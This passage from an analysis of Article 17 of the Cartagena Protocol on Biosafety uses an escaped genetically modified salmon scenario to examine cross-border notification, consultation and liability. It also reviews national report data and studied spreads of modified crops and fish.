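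Paragraph 1 also mentions relevant international organisations, "where appropriate", without naming any. The IUCN guide suggests UNEP or the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, depending on the release, as well as regional organisations. For escaped salmon, a regional fisheries body seems a natural choice.

### How soon "as soon as" is

Article 17 requires notification "as soon as the Party knows" but, unlike the international rules on disease outbreaks, sets no limit in hours. The IUCN guide interprets the phrase to mean immediately or without delay, and finds the same requirement in customary law and in other treaties on environmental emergencies.

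An open standard suits the variety of cases. A modified virus may need a telephone call within the hour, while a crop gene that has been spreading through wild grass for three seasons probably does not. But an open standard also makes it hard for a neighbour to prove that a warning was late. Suppose the ministry hears from the company on Friday afternoon and writes to the neighbouring State on Monday. The ministry could plead that it had to check the company's count. The neighbour could answer that the fish kept moving over the weekend and that a short message on Friday would have been enough.

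The neighbour has the better argument, since Article 17 does not require a State to wait for a verified count before giving warning. But the guide treats adequate staff, money and information systems as important for timely notice, so the same delay may be easier to excuse in a poor country than in a rich one. A fixed limit, such as 24 hours, would be easier to check, but it would still run from the moment the State knew, and the two governments would often dispute when that was.

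The guide presumes that the notification must be in writing, though neighbours may agree on faster means in a bilateral or regional arrangement.

### What the notification should contain

Under Article 17, as published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, a Party "shall" take measures to notify and the notification "shall" go out as soon as the Party knows, but the notification only "should" include the five items in paragraph 3. An incomplete notice sent at once therefore seems to satisfy the article better than a complete one sent late. However, the IUCN guide describes the five items as the minimum information for a notification, and a State that knew how many fish were missing but left the number out would struggle to show that it had taken appropriate measures.

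The European Union's 2003 regulation makes the same five items compulsory by replacing "should include" with "shall include". The effect is limited because the EU copied the Protocol's descriptions of the items, under which a State need only give "available" information about quantities, traits and possible harm, and an "estimated" date. The EU version still seems better designed, because the State must share the information it has and can't justify waiting until it has the rest.

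The table below shows how the ministry might fill in the list for the salmon. The middle column is what it could send on Friday, the day it found out, and the last column is what it might add over the following weeks. The additional figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Item in paragraph 3 | Friday's notification | Later additions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Quantity and traits | Up to 12,000 salmon missing from a stock of 40,000. Average weight 2 kg. Extra growth gene. Able to breed. | Divers found 1,500 dead fish under the cage and boats recaught 2,000, so about 8,500 are at large. |
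| (b) Circumstances, date and use | A storm tore a net on Monday night. The farm is 30 km from the border and raises the fish for food. | Inspectors found no older damage to the net, so the loss probably dates from the storm. |
| (c) Possible harm and ways to manage it | The fish may breed with wild salmon or compete with them for food. Nets near river mouths and reports from anglers could help. | Tests on recaught fish suggest that 5 per cent will be ready to breed this autumn, or about 425 of those at large. |
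| (d) Other relevant information | Direction of the coastal current. Laboratory method for detecting the gene. | Map of sightings and catches. |
| (e) Contact for questions | A biologist at the ministry, with a telephone number that works at the weekend. | No change. |

On Friday the ministry can be fairly sure of the contact, the fish's traits and the storm. Its count of escaped fish is only an upper limit, because some of the missing fish may be dead. The largest gap is in item (c). The ministry can copy the general risks from the farm's permit file, but it does not know how many fish will enter the neighbour's rivers or how many wild salmon spawn there.

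The second number, the count of wild spawners, matters because 425 breeding fish would make up about 2 per cent of the total in a river with 20,000 wild spawners but a majority in a river with 400. The neighbour probably has the better count of its own fish, which is a strong reason to send the incomplete notice early. Its biologists can then start working out the harm while the State of origin is still counting. Article 17 does not expressly require an updated notification, though the duty to consult in paragraph 4 should bring out most of the later information.

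The list also omits some things the neighbour would want. The risk assessment itself is missing because the chair chose information on risk management instead in the 1999 text. The place of the release is missing too, though "circumstances" presumably covers it.

The neighbouring State will probably need a laboratory test for the gene, but the notification covers this only under "any other relevant information". For organisms on the market, the European Union's deliberate-release directive requires the written consent to specify that the notifier will make control samples available to the competent authority on request. The authority would still have to share those samples with the foreign laboratory doing the test.

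Paragraph 3 does not specify a format or language. The IUCN guide infers from the general duty to prevent harm that the States should cooperate so that the information arrives in a usable form. For the salmon, one page in a language that the point of contact reads would be more useful than the whole permit file in its original language.

### Trade secrets

Some of this information may be commercially sensitive. The company may regard the DNA sequence it inserted as a trade secret, and the test for the gene may reveal part of that sequence. The company may also not want customers to learn that it has lost 30 per cent of its stock.

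An earlier draft of the accident article had its own paragraph on confidentiality, which negotiators moved to the general article on the subject, now Article 21. According to the IUCN guide, Article 21 does not allow methods and plans for emergency response to be confidential, and this likely covers "certain information" in an accident notification. A plan for recatching the salmon clearly could not be kept confidential. The test for the gene is less clear. A neighbour could claim that it is part of the response, since nobody can pick out the modified fish without it, and the company could reply that the sequence describes its product. The number of missing fish is not a method or a plan, but it would be strange to keep it secret when it is the first item listed in paragraph 3.

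EU law is similarly unclear. Article 16 of the European Union's 2003 regulation forbids the Commission and Member States to pass confidential information to third parties. It also lists information that can never be confidential, including a general description of the organism. But that list covers only material submitted under three articles of the regulation, and the article on accidents is not one of them. A company's lawyers could therefore argue that accident notices are entitled to more secrecy than export papers. The argument is not very convincing, because the article on accidents orders the State to inform the public and specifies what the information must include, which would make little sense if the company could veto it. A cautious official might still spend a day taking legal advice.

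Under the European Union's contained-use directive, users who notify the authority of their premises and planned work cannot keep secret the general characteristics of the micro-organisms, the location or the evaluation of foreseeable harm. After an escape, a company could hardly claim secrecy for facts that were already open to disclosure.

A government could also send the sensitive details directly to the affected States, with a request to keep them confidential, and post a shorter notice on the Clearing-House, where Article 20 of the Protocol protects confidential information.

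### When the affected State is not a Party

A non-Party is entitled to the same warning as a Party, and paragraph 3 recommends the same contents for both. Knowing where to send a non-Party's warning is harder, because paragraph 2 requires only Parties to name a point of contact, and the Protocol does not specify who should receive the warning if a non-Party has not named one.

If the non-Party belongs to the parent Convention, the IUCN guide suggests that the Convention's general duties to cooperate may be relevant. Those duties could help a Party that needed to warn Canada, but not one that needed to warn the United States, which is not a Party to the Convention either. The State of origin would probably go through an embassy or a ministry it already works with. This should be easy enough for neighbours with a lot of shared business, such as Mexico and the United States, but it would be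 slower between governments that rarely deal with each other.

A non-Party can solve the problem by voluntarily naming a contact. The guide recommends this, partly because it would also help the non-Party meet its own duties under customary law. Article 24 requires Parties to encourage non-Parties to contribute information to the Clearing-House. Naming a contact does not commit a government to anything else in the Protocol, so a country that stayed out because of its trade rules has little reason to refuse.

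## Consultation, emergency measures and who pays

Once the ministry has warned its neighbour about the salmon, paragraph 4 of Article 17 requires it to "immediately consult" every affected or potentially affected State. Those States can then choose their response, including emergency measures (urgent steps to stop or limit harm). Unlike notification, which can be a single message, consultation requires an exchange about matters such as how many boats the neighbour can send out.

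### What the State of origin has to do

The duty to consult is modest. The ministry has to answer questions, listen to the neighbour's plans and respond to them in good faith. It does not have to reach an agreement or draw up a joint plan, and paragraph 4 does not require it to clean up abroad or pay anyone else to do so.

The affected State chooses how to respond. Suppose the neighbour wants to put nets across the mouths of three rivers, and the ministry's biologists think this would kill more wild salmon than it would save. They can say so, but the neighbour can go ahead because the rivers are its own. The neighbour might also ask the ministry to send boats, or to make the company empty its remaining cages before the next storm. The ministry must discuss these requests but may refuse them. It would be hard to read a duty to help into "consult", because negotiators dropped assistance with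 emergency measures from the draft in 1998. But if another of the company's nets tore a week later, the neighbour could ask whether the ministry had taken appropriate measures to prevent accidental crossings, as Article 16 requires.

A government would breach paragraph 4 if it sent a notification and then stopped responding. Slow, vague answers might not be a breach, since the paragraph sets no minimum amount of contact.

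Article 17 also doesn't require any State to have an emergency plan. The Parties tried to fill this gap at their sixth meeting, in 2012, with decision BS-VI/16, published as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unintentional transboundary movements of living modified organisms (Article 17)*. It urges Parties to establish "a mechanism for emergency measures" and invites governments to cooperate on the technology and information they need to detect escapes and respond to them. To help them choose a response, it refers them to earlier decisions on detection and to general guidance on risk assessment, but notes that this guidance imposes no obligations. In 2016, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House, the Parties urged each other to post information about their emergency mechanisms. Because these decisions only urge, encourage and invite, a State that ignored them would not breach the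 Protocol.

### Telling a modified salmon from a wild one

The neighbour's first practical problem is finding out which fish are modified. An experienced angler can often recognise a farmed salmon by its worn fins, but only a laboratory test can detect the extra growth gene.

The usual method is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which detects a chosen stretch of DNA by copying it millions of times if the sample contains it. Laboratory staff clip a small piece of fin, extract the DNA and add primers, short pieces of DNA that match the two ends of that stretch.

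With the right primers, PCR can show whether the fish carries any inserted gene and which modified organism it is. A laboratory can often detect an inserted gene by looking for DNA sequences that many developers use. The best target for identifying the organism is the junction where the inserted gene meets the fish's own DNA, because that junction normally differs from one modified line to another. The developer knows the sequence at the junction, but an outside laboratory may have to work it out, and the neighbour doesn't have time for that in the first week.

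The laboratory also needs a reference sample of the modified salmon to test alongside the fish from the river. Without it, the laboratory cannot tell whether 200 negative results mean that the river is free of modified salmon or that the test has failed. Often only the developer has such a sample.

The Parties' 2018 call for operators to supply such material, decision CP-9/11, is rather weak. Under the text in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2018), the requirement must comply with national legislation, the access may be "indirect", and the operator may provide information instead of access. It also does not specify whose laboratory should benefit. The ministry could probably obtain a sample from the salmon company under domestic law, but the neighbour's laboratory has no power over a foreign company and would depend on the ministry to forward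 it. Paragraph 4 gives the neighbour an opportunity to ask for the sample.

Four years later the problem remained. Decision CP-10/11, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2023), lists a lack of accessible reference materials and of money among the difficulties that Parties had identified. By then the Protocol's Network of Laboratories had compiled technical tools, and the Secretariat had published a training manual on detection and identification. The Parties welcomed the manual and encouraged one another to build regional networks. The tools and manual are useful to a laboratory whose trained staff have no experience of salmon, but the laboratory still needs the sample. They help least with organisms that no government has authorised, since the developer may never have given anyone a test for them. In the same decision, the Parties recognised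 a need for training on unauthorised organisms.

The neighbour would find little guidance from the Parties specific to fish. In 2018 they called for broad cooperation on assessing the risks of modified fish. At their next meeting, in decision CP-10/10, they chose not to develop further guidance on the subject for the time being because views differed on whether it was needed.

### Containing the organism and checking that it has gone

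If the neighbour can identify the fish, it can try to contain them by removing as many as possible before they spawn, for example by setting nets near the river mouths and asking anglers to keep every farmed-looking salmon they catch. After spawning, it would have to look for young fish that carry the gene but look wild, and netting would help much less.

Monitoring is also needed, and becomes harder as the eradication succeeds. Suppose a share *p* of the salmon in a river is modified, biologists catch *n* fish at random, and their test never misses a modified one. The chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 2 per cent of the fish are modified, the biologists need to test 149 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If netting cuts the share to 0.2 per cent, they need to test about 1,500. A government that wants to declare a river clear must therefore do most of its testing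 after the public has lost interest, probably over several seasons.

Plants can be even harder to eradicate. Scotts, an American lawn-care company, and the seed company Monsanto developed a creeping bentgrass for golf courses that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. In 2003 strong winds carried seed out of a trial field in central Oregon. Scotts spent years trying to remove the escaped plants, and in 2007 the US Department of Agriculture fined it $500,000 over its handling of the trials. In 2010 more of the grass was found in the wild on Oregon's border with Idaho, and it was still growing in both states when the department stopped regulating it in 2017. Bentgrass is hard to remove because its seed is tiny, it spreads along irrigation ditches, and glyphosate, the obvious weedkiller to use, does not kill this variety. Article 17 did not apply, because the grass stayed within one country and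 that country is not a Party. But if grass like this had spread into a neighbouring State for a few seasons before that State was warned, it could have done little except control the grass long-term or accept it.

### The agreement on liability

Article 17 does not settle who pays for the nets and the laboratory. Article 27 provided for later talks, which led to the Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress. Governments adopted it on 15 October 2010, and it entered into force on 5 March 2018.

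Negotiators mainly had to choose between civil liability and an administrative approach. Under civil liability, a person who has suffered damage sues whoever caused it. Under an administrative approach, a public authority orders the operator to deal with the damage, or deals with it and charges the operator. *Nagoya-KL Supplementary Protocol* (Nijar and Gan, 2012) describes a compromise reached in Bonn in 2008, under which the binding treaty would concentrate on the administrative approach and contain one provision on civil liability. The last disputes were over products made from modified organisms and over financial security, meaning insurance or other proof that an operator can pay. The book is a participant's account, since Gurdial Singh Nijar negotiated for Malaysia, whose government funded it, but the co-chairs of the talks vouch for it in their foreword.

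The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (2011) applies to damage from the unintentional movements that Article 17 covers, from illegal movements, and from authorised uses of intentionally shipped organisms. The damage must occur in an area under a Party's national jurisdiction, which excludes the high seas.

Article 3 of the Supplementary Protocol requires a Party's implementing law to apply also to damage from organisms that arrive from non-Parties. Mexico is a Party, so its law must cover damage from a modified organism that crosses from the United States, which is not a Party, even if Mexico received no warning.

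The treaty defines "damage" as a measurable or otherwise observable adverse effect on biological diversity that is also significant. Long-term change, meaning change that natural recovery will not reverse within a reasonable time, counts towards significance. Authorities must take scientific baselines into account where they exist. If nobody counted the wild salmon before the storm, it will be hard to prove that their number fell or that the escaped fish were the reason. The treaty leaves the rules for proving causation to domestic law.

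Under Article 5, reproduced in the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Article 5. Response measures*, a Party must require the operator to inform the competent authority immediately when damage occurs, evaluate the damage and take response measures, which are reasonable actions to prevent, limit or repair it. The authority must identify the operator, make its own evaluation and decide what the operator should do. It may also take the measures itself, particularly if the operator fails to, and has the right to recover its costs. An operator can ask for a review of the authority's orders, but the authority can still act while the review is pending unless domestic law provides otherwise.

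The Party must require an operator to act before any damage occurs if the available information indicates that damage is sufficiently likely without timely measures. This is important for escaped animals, because the best time to act is usually before they breed. But the duty to immediately inform the authority arises only "in the event of damage", so it would not have obliged the salmon company to report on Wednesday, when it had lost its fish but nobody had yet identified any harm. The Supplementary Protocol adds a way to recover costs but does little to speed up the first report.

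A government can also comply with fairly weak rules. It may exempt damage caused by natural disasters or war, and add "any other exemptions or mitigations" it considers appropriate. It may set time limits and cap the costs that its authority can recover. The negotiators agreed only that Parties "retain the right" to provide for financial security, and that the Secretariat would later study the options. A consultant's draft of that study went out for peer review in 2021, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Where a country does not require financial security, an authority may win its claim against a small company that has no money to pay.

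In July 2026 the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol* listed 55 Parties to the Supplementary Protocol (54 States and the European Union), just under a third of the number bound by the Cartagena Protocol. India, Japan and Mexico have joined. Brazil signed but has not ratified, and China, Malaysia and South Africa did not sign. Among countries that farm salmon, Norway, the United Kingdom and Ireland have joined both treaties, while Canada, Chile, Iceland and the United States have joined neither.

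There seems to be no public record of an authority using the Supplementary Protocol to make an operator pay. The treaty may still have had an effect. It works through domestic law, so an official who ordered a clean-up would probably cite a national statute and might never mention the treaty. Operators may also take more care because they could face a bill, though that would be very hard to measure. But after eight years without a well-known case, there is little evidence of how the rules would work across a border.

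### Who pays for the salmon

Suppose the neighbour has joined the Supplementary Protocol. After talking to the ministry over the weekend, it sets nets at three river mouths on Monday, a week after the storm. By the end of autumn, its crews have caught 5,000 of the 8,500 salmon at large. The response costs €600,000, with €400,000 for boats and nets, €50,000 for laboratory work and €150,000 for monitoring over the next three years. The neighbour's authority then bills the company.

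What the authority can recover depends heavily on the neighbour's own law.

| Situation | Company pays | Neighbour bears |
|---|---|---|
| The law has no cap or exemption that applies, and the company pays | €600,000 | Nothing |
| The law caps recovery at €250,000, and the company pays | €250,000 | €350,000 |
| The law exempts natural disasters, and the storm qualifies | Nothing | €600,000 |
| The company refuses to pay, and the authority cannot enforce the bill | Nothing | €600,000 |

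A legislature may have adopted the cap or the exemption to protect its own fish farmers, without considering that a foreign company would benefit too. Whether the storm qualifies as a natural disaster would probably depend on how unusual it was. If storms of that strength hit the coast every few winters, the neighbour could fairly argue that the company should have bought stronger nets.

Enforcement may be the larger obstacle, because the company, its cages and its bank account are all in the State of origin. The Supplementary Protocol gives the neighbour's authority a right to recover costs but has no rules on making a foreign operator pay, so the authority would need help from the other country's courts or government. If both States have joined the Protocol, the neighbour could argue that the State of origin must itself require the company to respond, because Article 5 obliges "Parties"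 to do this without limiting the duty to the Party where the damage occurs. This argument is reasonable but untested, and the State of origin could reply that its officials have no authority over rivers in another country.

The company might also deny that the fish were its own. A test for the junction identifies the modified line but not the farm, so if two farms on the coast raise the same line, the neighbour would need other evidence, such as the size of the fish or when they appeared.

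The State of origin probably owes nothing itself. It warned the neighbour on the day it learned of the escape and consulted it at once, and neither Article 17 nor the Supplementary Protocol makes a State pay simply because an escape began on its territory. If the ministry had kept quiet for a month, the neighbour could have brought a claim against the State of origin under the general law of State responsibility, which the Supplementary Protocol does not affect. The neighbour would then have had to show how many more fish it could have caught with an earlier warning.

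Anglers who lost a season's income would have to rely on ordinary civil liability. The Supplementary Protocol requires Parties to aim for adequate rules on such losses but lets them keep their existing law.

Some of the 3,500 fish that the crews missed may still breed with wild salmon. Under the Supplementary Protocol, the first choice for repair is to restore biological diversity to its earlier condition or the nearest equivalent. That may no longer be possible if the growth gene has entered a river's wild population. The authority could then use the treaty's second option and have what was lost replaced, elsewhere if necessary. For example, the company might pay to improve the spawning grounds of a different river, while the modified gene stayed in the first one.

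## How the duty has worked in practice

There is almost no public record of notifications under Article 17. In early 2012 the Biosafety Clearing-House held no information on accidental crossings, according to *Monitoring and Reporting (Article 33)* (2012), an analysis of the second national reports by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). It still held none in October 2016, according to the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of Information Contained in the Third National Reports* (2016). A notice may have been posted since. A few governments say that they warned their neighbours directly. Most of what is known about those warnings comes from the national reports, which Parties send to the Secretariat every few years to show how they are carrying out the Protocol.

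### What governments have reported

By the end of 2011, when the second round of reports closed, 143 of the 161 Parties had sent one. The CBD Secretariat's *Unintentional Transboundary Movements of Living Modified Organisms and Emergency Measures (Article 17)* (2012) gives their answers on accidental crossings. One question was how often, in the reporting period, a Party had received information about an occurrence that led or may have led to such a crossing. Of the 142 Parties that answered, 133 had never received any. The other nine had, six of them fewer than five times, one fewer than ten times, and two more than ten times, so together they must have received information at least 29 times.

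The question covered crossings "to or from" a Party's territory, so a government could count a report from a domestic company as well as a warning from abroad. The nine Parties may therefore have received no Article 17 notifications.

Eight of the nine gave details. Two had notified the affected or potentially affected States every time, and six had never done so. One had always consulted those States immediately, one had consulted them in some cases, and six never had. The published figures don't show how many of the six that never notified other States breached the duty. A Party may have had nobody to notify if the organism had entered from abroad, and it had no duty to notify anyone if its own escaped organism was unlikely to do significant harm abroad.

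The third round closed in August 2016 with fewer reports, although the Protocol had more Parties by then.

| | Second reports (to end of 2011) | Third reports (to August 2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Parties that reported | 143 of 161 | 124 of 170 |
| Had measures to prevent accidental crossings, at least to some extent | 81 (57%) | 82 (66%) |
| Had no such measures | 61 (43%) | 42 (34%) |
| Had a mechanism for emergency measures | 80 (56%) | 80 (65%) |
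| Had never received information about a possible crossing | 133 (94%) | 119 (96%) |
| Had received such information | 9 | 5 |
| Notified other States every time / sometimes / never | 2 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Consulted other States every time / sometimes / never | 1 / 1 / 6 | 1 / 1 / 3 |

The percentage of Parties with an emergency mechanism rose because 19 fewer Parties reported. The number with a mechanism was 80 in each round, even though the third questionnaire also accepted mechanisms that existed only "to some extent". Reports from small island States fell from 22 to 15, and those from the least developed countries fell from 39 to 30. Countries in these groups had often lacked such mechanisms in the second round, so the missing reports probably made the third-round results look better than they were.

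The third questionnaire also had a new question about whether a country could take appropriate measures if a modified organism escaped. Half of the Parties said yes, including every reporting Party in Western Europe and Others, a United Nations regional group that includes New Zealand. Only 31 per cent of Parties in Africa and 13 per cent of small island States said yes.

Later rounds of national reports show that biosafety law in general has continued to spread. In the second reports, 108 Parties had fully or partly put in place the national measures needed for the Protocol, and in the third reports 107 had. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *CPB*, a running tally of the fifth national reports, shows 133 out of 149. These measures cover the whole Protocol, most of which concerns planned shipments, so a country can have them without a working procedure for accidents. In the second round, many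 Parties had named the responsible office but were still working out how to notify other States.

The Parties now also have an indicator for this part of the Protocol. According to the Biosafety Clearing-House, it tracks the percentage of Parties with measures to prevent and address illegal and unintentional crossings, with the fourth reports, from 2019, as its baseline. It should show whether more countries have such measures, but not whether any of them warned a neighbour.

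The fifth reports were due by 28 February 2026. At their twelfth meeting, the Parties planned to review how many had been submitted, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's list of preparations. The parent Convention's own conference was scheduled for 19 to 30 October 2026, according to IISD. Counting the reports would not by itself reveal any actual case.

### How far to trust the reports

Governments' answers were often wrong where the Secretariat could check them. In the second round, 93 Parties (65 per cent) said they had posted the details of a point of contact for Article 17 notifications. The Clearing-House had such details for only 71, or 44 per cent of all Parties at the time, so at least 22 of the claims were mistaken. A ministry with an urgent warning to send would have found no emergency contact there for more than half of the countries bound by the Protocol, although each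 should have posted one by the day it joined.

The answers on emergency measures are harder to explain. Twenty-three Parties said they had taken such measures in response to information about releases that led or may have led to an accidental crossing, but only nine said they had received such information in the reporting period. At least 14 Parties therefore reported acting on information that, by their own account, they had not received in that period.

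Some of these countries may have had earlier incidents in mind, since the question about measures did not clearly have the same time limit. Others may have read "emergency measures" loosely and counted a seizure of modified seed at a port, or the existence of an emergency law. So 23 is not a usable estimate of how many countries have responded to an escape.

The third reports have similar problems. Three Parties said that information on accidental crossings was available and on the Clearing-House, and one of the five that gave details said it had notified the Clearing-House of every occurrence, but the CBD Secretariat looked there and found no such information. Two Parties said they had notified other States at least sometimes, yet in answer to the next question, three said they had told the affected State but not the Clearing-House.

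At their eleventh meeting, the Parties urged one another to make what they post on the Clearing-House consistent with their national reports, according to the CBD. For Article 17, the reports seem somewhat reliable on whether a country has a law or a laboratory, which an official can look up, but much less reliable on how many incidents there were and what anyone did about them. Even the figure of 133 Parties that had never received information may be too high, because some officials who filled in the form may not have known what colleagues in other ministries, such as fisheries, had heard.

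### Cases that governments described

Four governments described actual releases in the second round, and none of the four releases led to a full Article 17 notification.

Sweden came closest to giving notice under the duty. A modified potato approved only for field trials had appeared there among plants of another modified potato approved for commercial growing. This was presumably the 2010 mix-up, when the chemical company BASF's trial potato Amadea turned up in northern Swedish fields of its starch potato Amflora. Sweden did not consider the mixing an environmental risk, but it immediately told the other EU Member States that grew the commercial variety. It told nobody outside the EU and posted nothing on the Clearing-House, because it saw no risk of the potato crossing a border.

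Sweden was probably right that Article 17 did not apply. Potatoes spread mainly by their tubers, which do not travel far without help, and they do not readily breed with any wild relatives in Europe. The warning was still useful because other countries growing the same variety might have received seed potatoes from the same mixed stock, and they could check their fields. Sweden warned other governments, even though the Protocol probably did not require it, because it dealt with them every week and had an obvious reason to tell them.

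Zambia reported that it had told only the exporter about its release, and not other States, international organisations or the Clearing-House. Telling the exporter made some sense, because an exporter can check its stocks and stop further shipments, but it would not have helped any of Zambia's eight neighbours look for the organism. Whether Zambia should have warned them depends on what the organism was and how much harm it could do, and the CBD Secretariat gives neither. Zambia takes modified organisms seriously, and in 2002 it refused modified maize as food aid during a severe food shortage.

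Mexico and the Netherlands both contained the organisms that had escaped. Each then decided that its release was unlikely to lead to an accidental border crossing, and that Article 17 required nothing more. Those decisions may well have been correct, but outsiders cannot check them, because each government decided alone and the published account names neither the organism nor the place.

Other governments described organisms coming in. Ghana said it was aware of possible transfers into its territory, and Venezuela suspected some but had not verified them. Angola, the Czech Republic, France and Honduras had found modified organisms in imported food or seed. These last four cases are part of the wider problem of unapproved crops in commodity trade, where a shipment carries the organism across the border and there is usually no release to trigger Article 17. In the third round, a government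 in Central and Eastern Europe also reported small amounts of modified soybean in maize samples. The Secretariat mentions no warning from a country of origin in any of these cases, so the receiving countries seem to have found out on their own, if they found out at all.

### The call for more cases

By 2014 the Parties had decided they needed better information. In decision BS-VII/10 they invited governments to submit "actual cases" of accidental crossings, along with case studies of their emergency mechanisms, rapid alert systems and monitoring. They also asked the Secretariat to create a system on the Clearing-House that would make notifications of accidental crossings easy to identify, according to the CBD. There were apparently no such notifications at that point.

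The CBD Secretariat's *Submission of information requested in decision on unintentional transboundary movements* (2015) set a deadline of 31 August 2015 and drew 13 submissions, a small number for a treaty with about 170 Parties. The number of actual cases reported was probably smaller, because the call also asked for views on the difference between unintentional and illegal crossings, to be sent in a separate document. A government could therefore send two submissions, one giving opinions and one describing its alert system, without reporting a case.

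Governments do answer such requests when the subject is easier, as a later call showed. After their 2016 meeting, the Parties asked for information about laboratories and their needs, and the Convention on Biological Diversity received 32 submissions, more than twice as many as for the earlier call. Its note for the 2018 meeting, under an agenda item that still had Article 17 in its title, dealt with laboratory capacity and training and reported no escapes. Listing the equipment a laboratory lacks is easier for an official than writing up an accident for which a neighbour might want compensation. The lists may also have brought in money for equipment, since the Secretariat suggested that the Parties invite the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, to pay for regional projects.

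### Three spreads that scientists have studied

Academics have described several spreads of modified organisms in much more detail than governments have. Three of the better-known cases show how easily a spread can fall outside Article 17.

In 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela of the University of California, Berkeley, reported in *Nature* that traditional maize varieties in the mountains of Oaxaca, Mexico, carried genes from modified maize. Mexico had not allowed farmers to plant modified maize since 1998. Other scientists attacked the study's methods, and in 2002 the journal stated that the evidence had not been strong enough to justify publication. A larger survey of fields in the same region, sampled in 2003 and 2004, found no such genes, but in 2009 another team reported finding them in some places. The most likely source was grain imported from the United States for food, which some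 farmers probably sowed.

Article 17 put no duty on the United States because the Protocol was not in force in 2001, the United States has never joined it, and the grain crossed the border in deliberate shipments. Once the Protocol was in force, a release from Mexican farmers' fields was under Mexico's jurisdiction. Mexico would have had to warn neighbouring Guatemala, which also has many traditional maize varieties, if it had concluded that the genes might spread there and were likely to do significant harm. But scientists could not agree for most of a decade on whether the genes were present at all, so they were far from establishing likely harm. In 2016 the Clearing-House had no record of a warning from Mexico to Guatemala.

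The second spread began with spilled seed in Switzerland, which does not allow farmers to grow modified crops commercially. Surveys in 2011 and 2012 found oilseed rape plants resistant to glyphosate, a weedkiller, beside railway tracks and around the Rhine port in Basel. Later work suggested that much of the seed had arrived as an impurity in wheat from Canada. The plants do well beside railways because railway companies use glyphosate to kill other plants there.

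Most of the conditions in Article 17 are arguably met here. Switzerland is a Party, the seed spilled on its territory, and published surveys had made the plants known. Basel lies on the borders with both France and Germany, so trains could easily carry seed across. The harm condition is harder to meet. Oilseed rape can breed with some wild relatives, but resistance to glyphosate helps a plant only where someone sprays it, and it is hard to argue that a few hundred plants on railway gravel were likely to do significant damage to biological diversity in Germany. Switzerland could reasonably have decided that it owed no formal notice. A short message to its two neighbours would still have taken little effort, and might have prompted them to check their own tracks.

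The third case involves zebrafish that companies sell with added jellyfish or coral genes, which make them glow. Brazil has not approved these fish, but breeders there have raised them anyway, and some escaped from fish farms in the south-east. In 2022 Brazilian biologists reported that the fish were living and breeding in streams of the Atlantic Forest, a region with many species found nowhere else. This is probably the most worrying of the three spreads for biological diversity. But the streams drain to the sea inside Brazil and zebrafish live in fresh water, so they are very unlikely to swim to another country, and Article 17 did not apply. If the original fish came from abroad without permission, the rule on illegal movements applied instead.

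These three spreads are a biased sample. They are well known because researchers looked for them and published what they found, and a spread that a government noticed but kept quiet about would not be on the list. They still show that modified organisms can establish themselves in the wild, or appear to, without creating a clear duty for anyone to warn others.

### Why there have been so few warnings

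The best-supported explanation is that governments have heard of some escapes, but few of these seemed likely to cross a border and do significant harm on the other side. Only four governments described a release in the second round, and three of them, Sweden, Mexico and the Netherlands, gave reasons of this kind.

The kinds of organism in use also make this plausible. Most modified organisms outside laboratories are crops such as soybeans, maize and cotton, with added genes that protect them from a weedkiller or from insects. These crops usually compete poorly with wild plants outside a field. Many countries have few modified organisms that could escape. In the third round, 90 of the 124 reporting Parties had never taken a decision on importing a modified organism for release into the environment.

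This explanation has a weakness, because it relies on each government's judgement of its own case. A State that honestly finds harm unlikely and a State that wants to avoid embarrassment can both decline to notify others and say that harm was unlikely.

By October 2016, seven Parties had posted notices of illegal movements on the Clearing-House, compared with none for accidental ones. The Parties would use the same laboratories, officials and website for both, so lack of skill with these cannot be the whole explanation for the missing accidental notices. The threshold differs, because a movement can be illegal without being likely to cause harm. The reporting country also differs. A country that reports an illegal movement is often the one that received the organism and has a complaint to make, whereas Article 17 requires the country where the escape happened to report on itself. The comparison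 is consistent with either a high threshold or reluctance to admit a mistake, and probably both contribute.

Weak detection clearly contributes too, though it explains some countries' silence better than others'. In the second round, at least five of the 19 reporting Parties in the Western Europe and Others group (26 per cent) had received information about a possible crossing, compared with at most four of the other 124 Parties (about 3 per cent). Richer countries may account for some of this gap because they do more research with modified organisms and so have more that could escape, but much of it is probably because they look harder. In the third round, 45 Parties had no mechanism for monitoring the effects of modified organisms in the environment, 52 had no laboratory certified to detect them, and 55 had no customs officer trained to identify them. Three governments described their borders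 as "porous".

Weak detection does not seem to be the main cause, though. If it were, countries with good laboratories should have sent a fair number of warnings. Every reporting Party in Western Europe and Others said in the third round that it could detect modified organisms. Yet in the second round most Parties in that group had heard of no possible crossing, and four of the five that gave details had never consulted another State. A laboratory also helps only after someone has decided to take a sample. Better laboratories in Africa and on small islands would probably uncover more escapes, but Western Europe's experience suggests that few of these would lead to a notification.

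Fear of losing trade is harder to assess, because no government is likely to admit it in a national report. The fear would be reasonable, since Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases of American wheat in 2013 after an unapproved modified variety appeared on a single farm in Oregon. In both rounds of national reports, some Parties said that they had told the affected State but not the Clearing-House, which anyone can read, although Article 17 requires both. This could reflect worry about export markets, or it could be that an official had already telephoned the right person in the neighbouring country and saw no point in filling in a web form. Without a case in which a government hid a harmful escape and its reasons later came out, fear of losing trade remains a plausible contributing cause with little direct evidence.

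The lack of notifications is partly due to the fact that three of the five countries that grow the most modified crops (the United States, Argentina and Canada) are not Parties to the Protocol. In the late 1990s, modified soybeans spread from Argentina into southern Brazil when farmers smuggled the seed. Even if the Protocol had existed then and the seed had blown across the border, Argentina, as a non-Party, would have had no duty under Article 17 to warn Brazil.

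Brazil is a Party, so non-membership cannot explain why it has not notified other States. It grows more modified crops than any country except the United States and borders ten other countries and territories. Most of its modified crop is soybeans, which largely pollinate themselves and rarely survive long outside a field. Argentina, Paraguay, Uruguay and Bolivia also grow modified soybeans, so a stray Brazilian plant would seldom bring them a risk they had not already accepted in their own fields.

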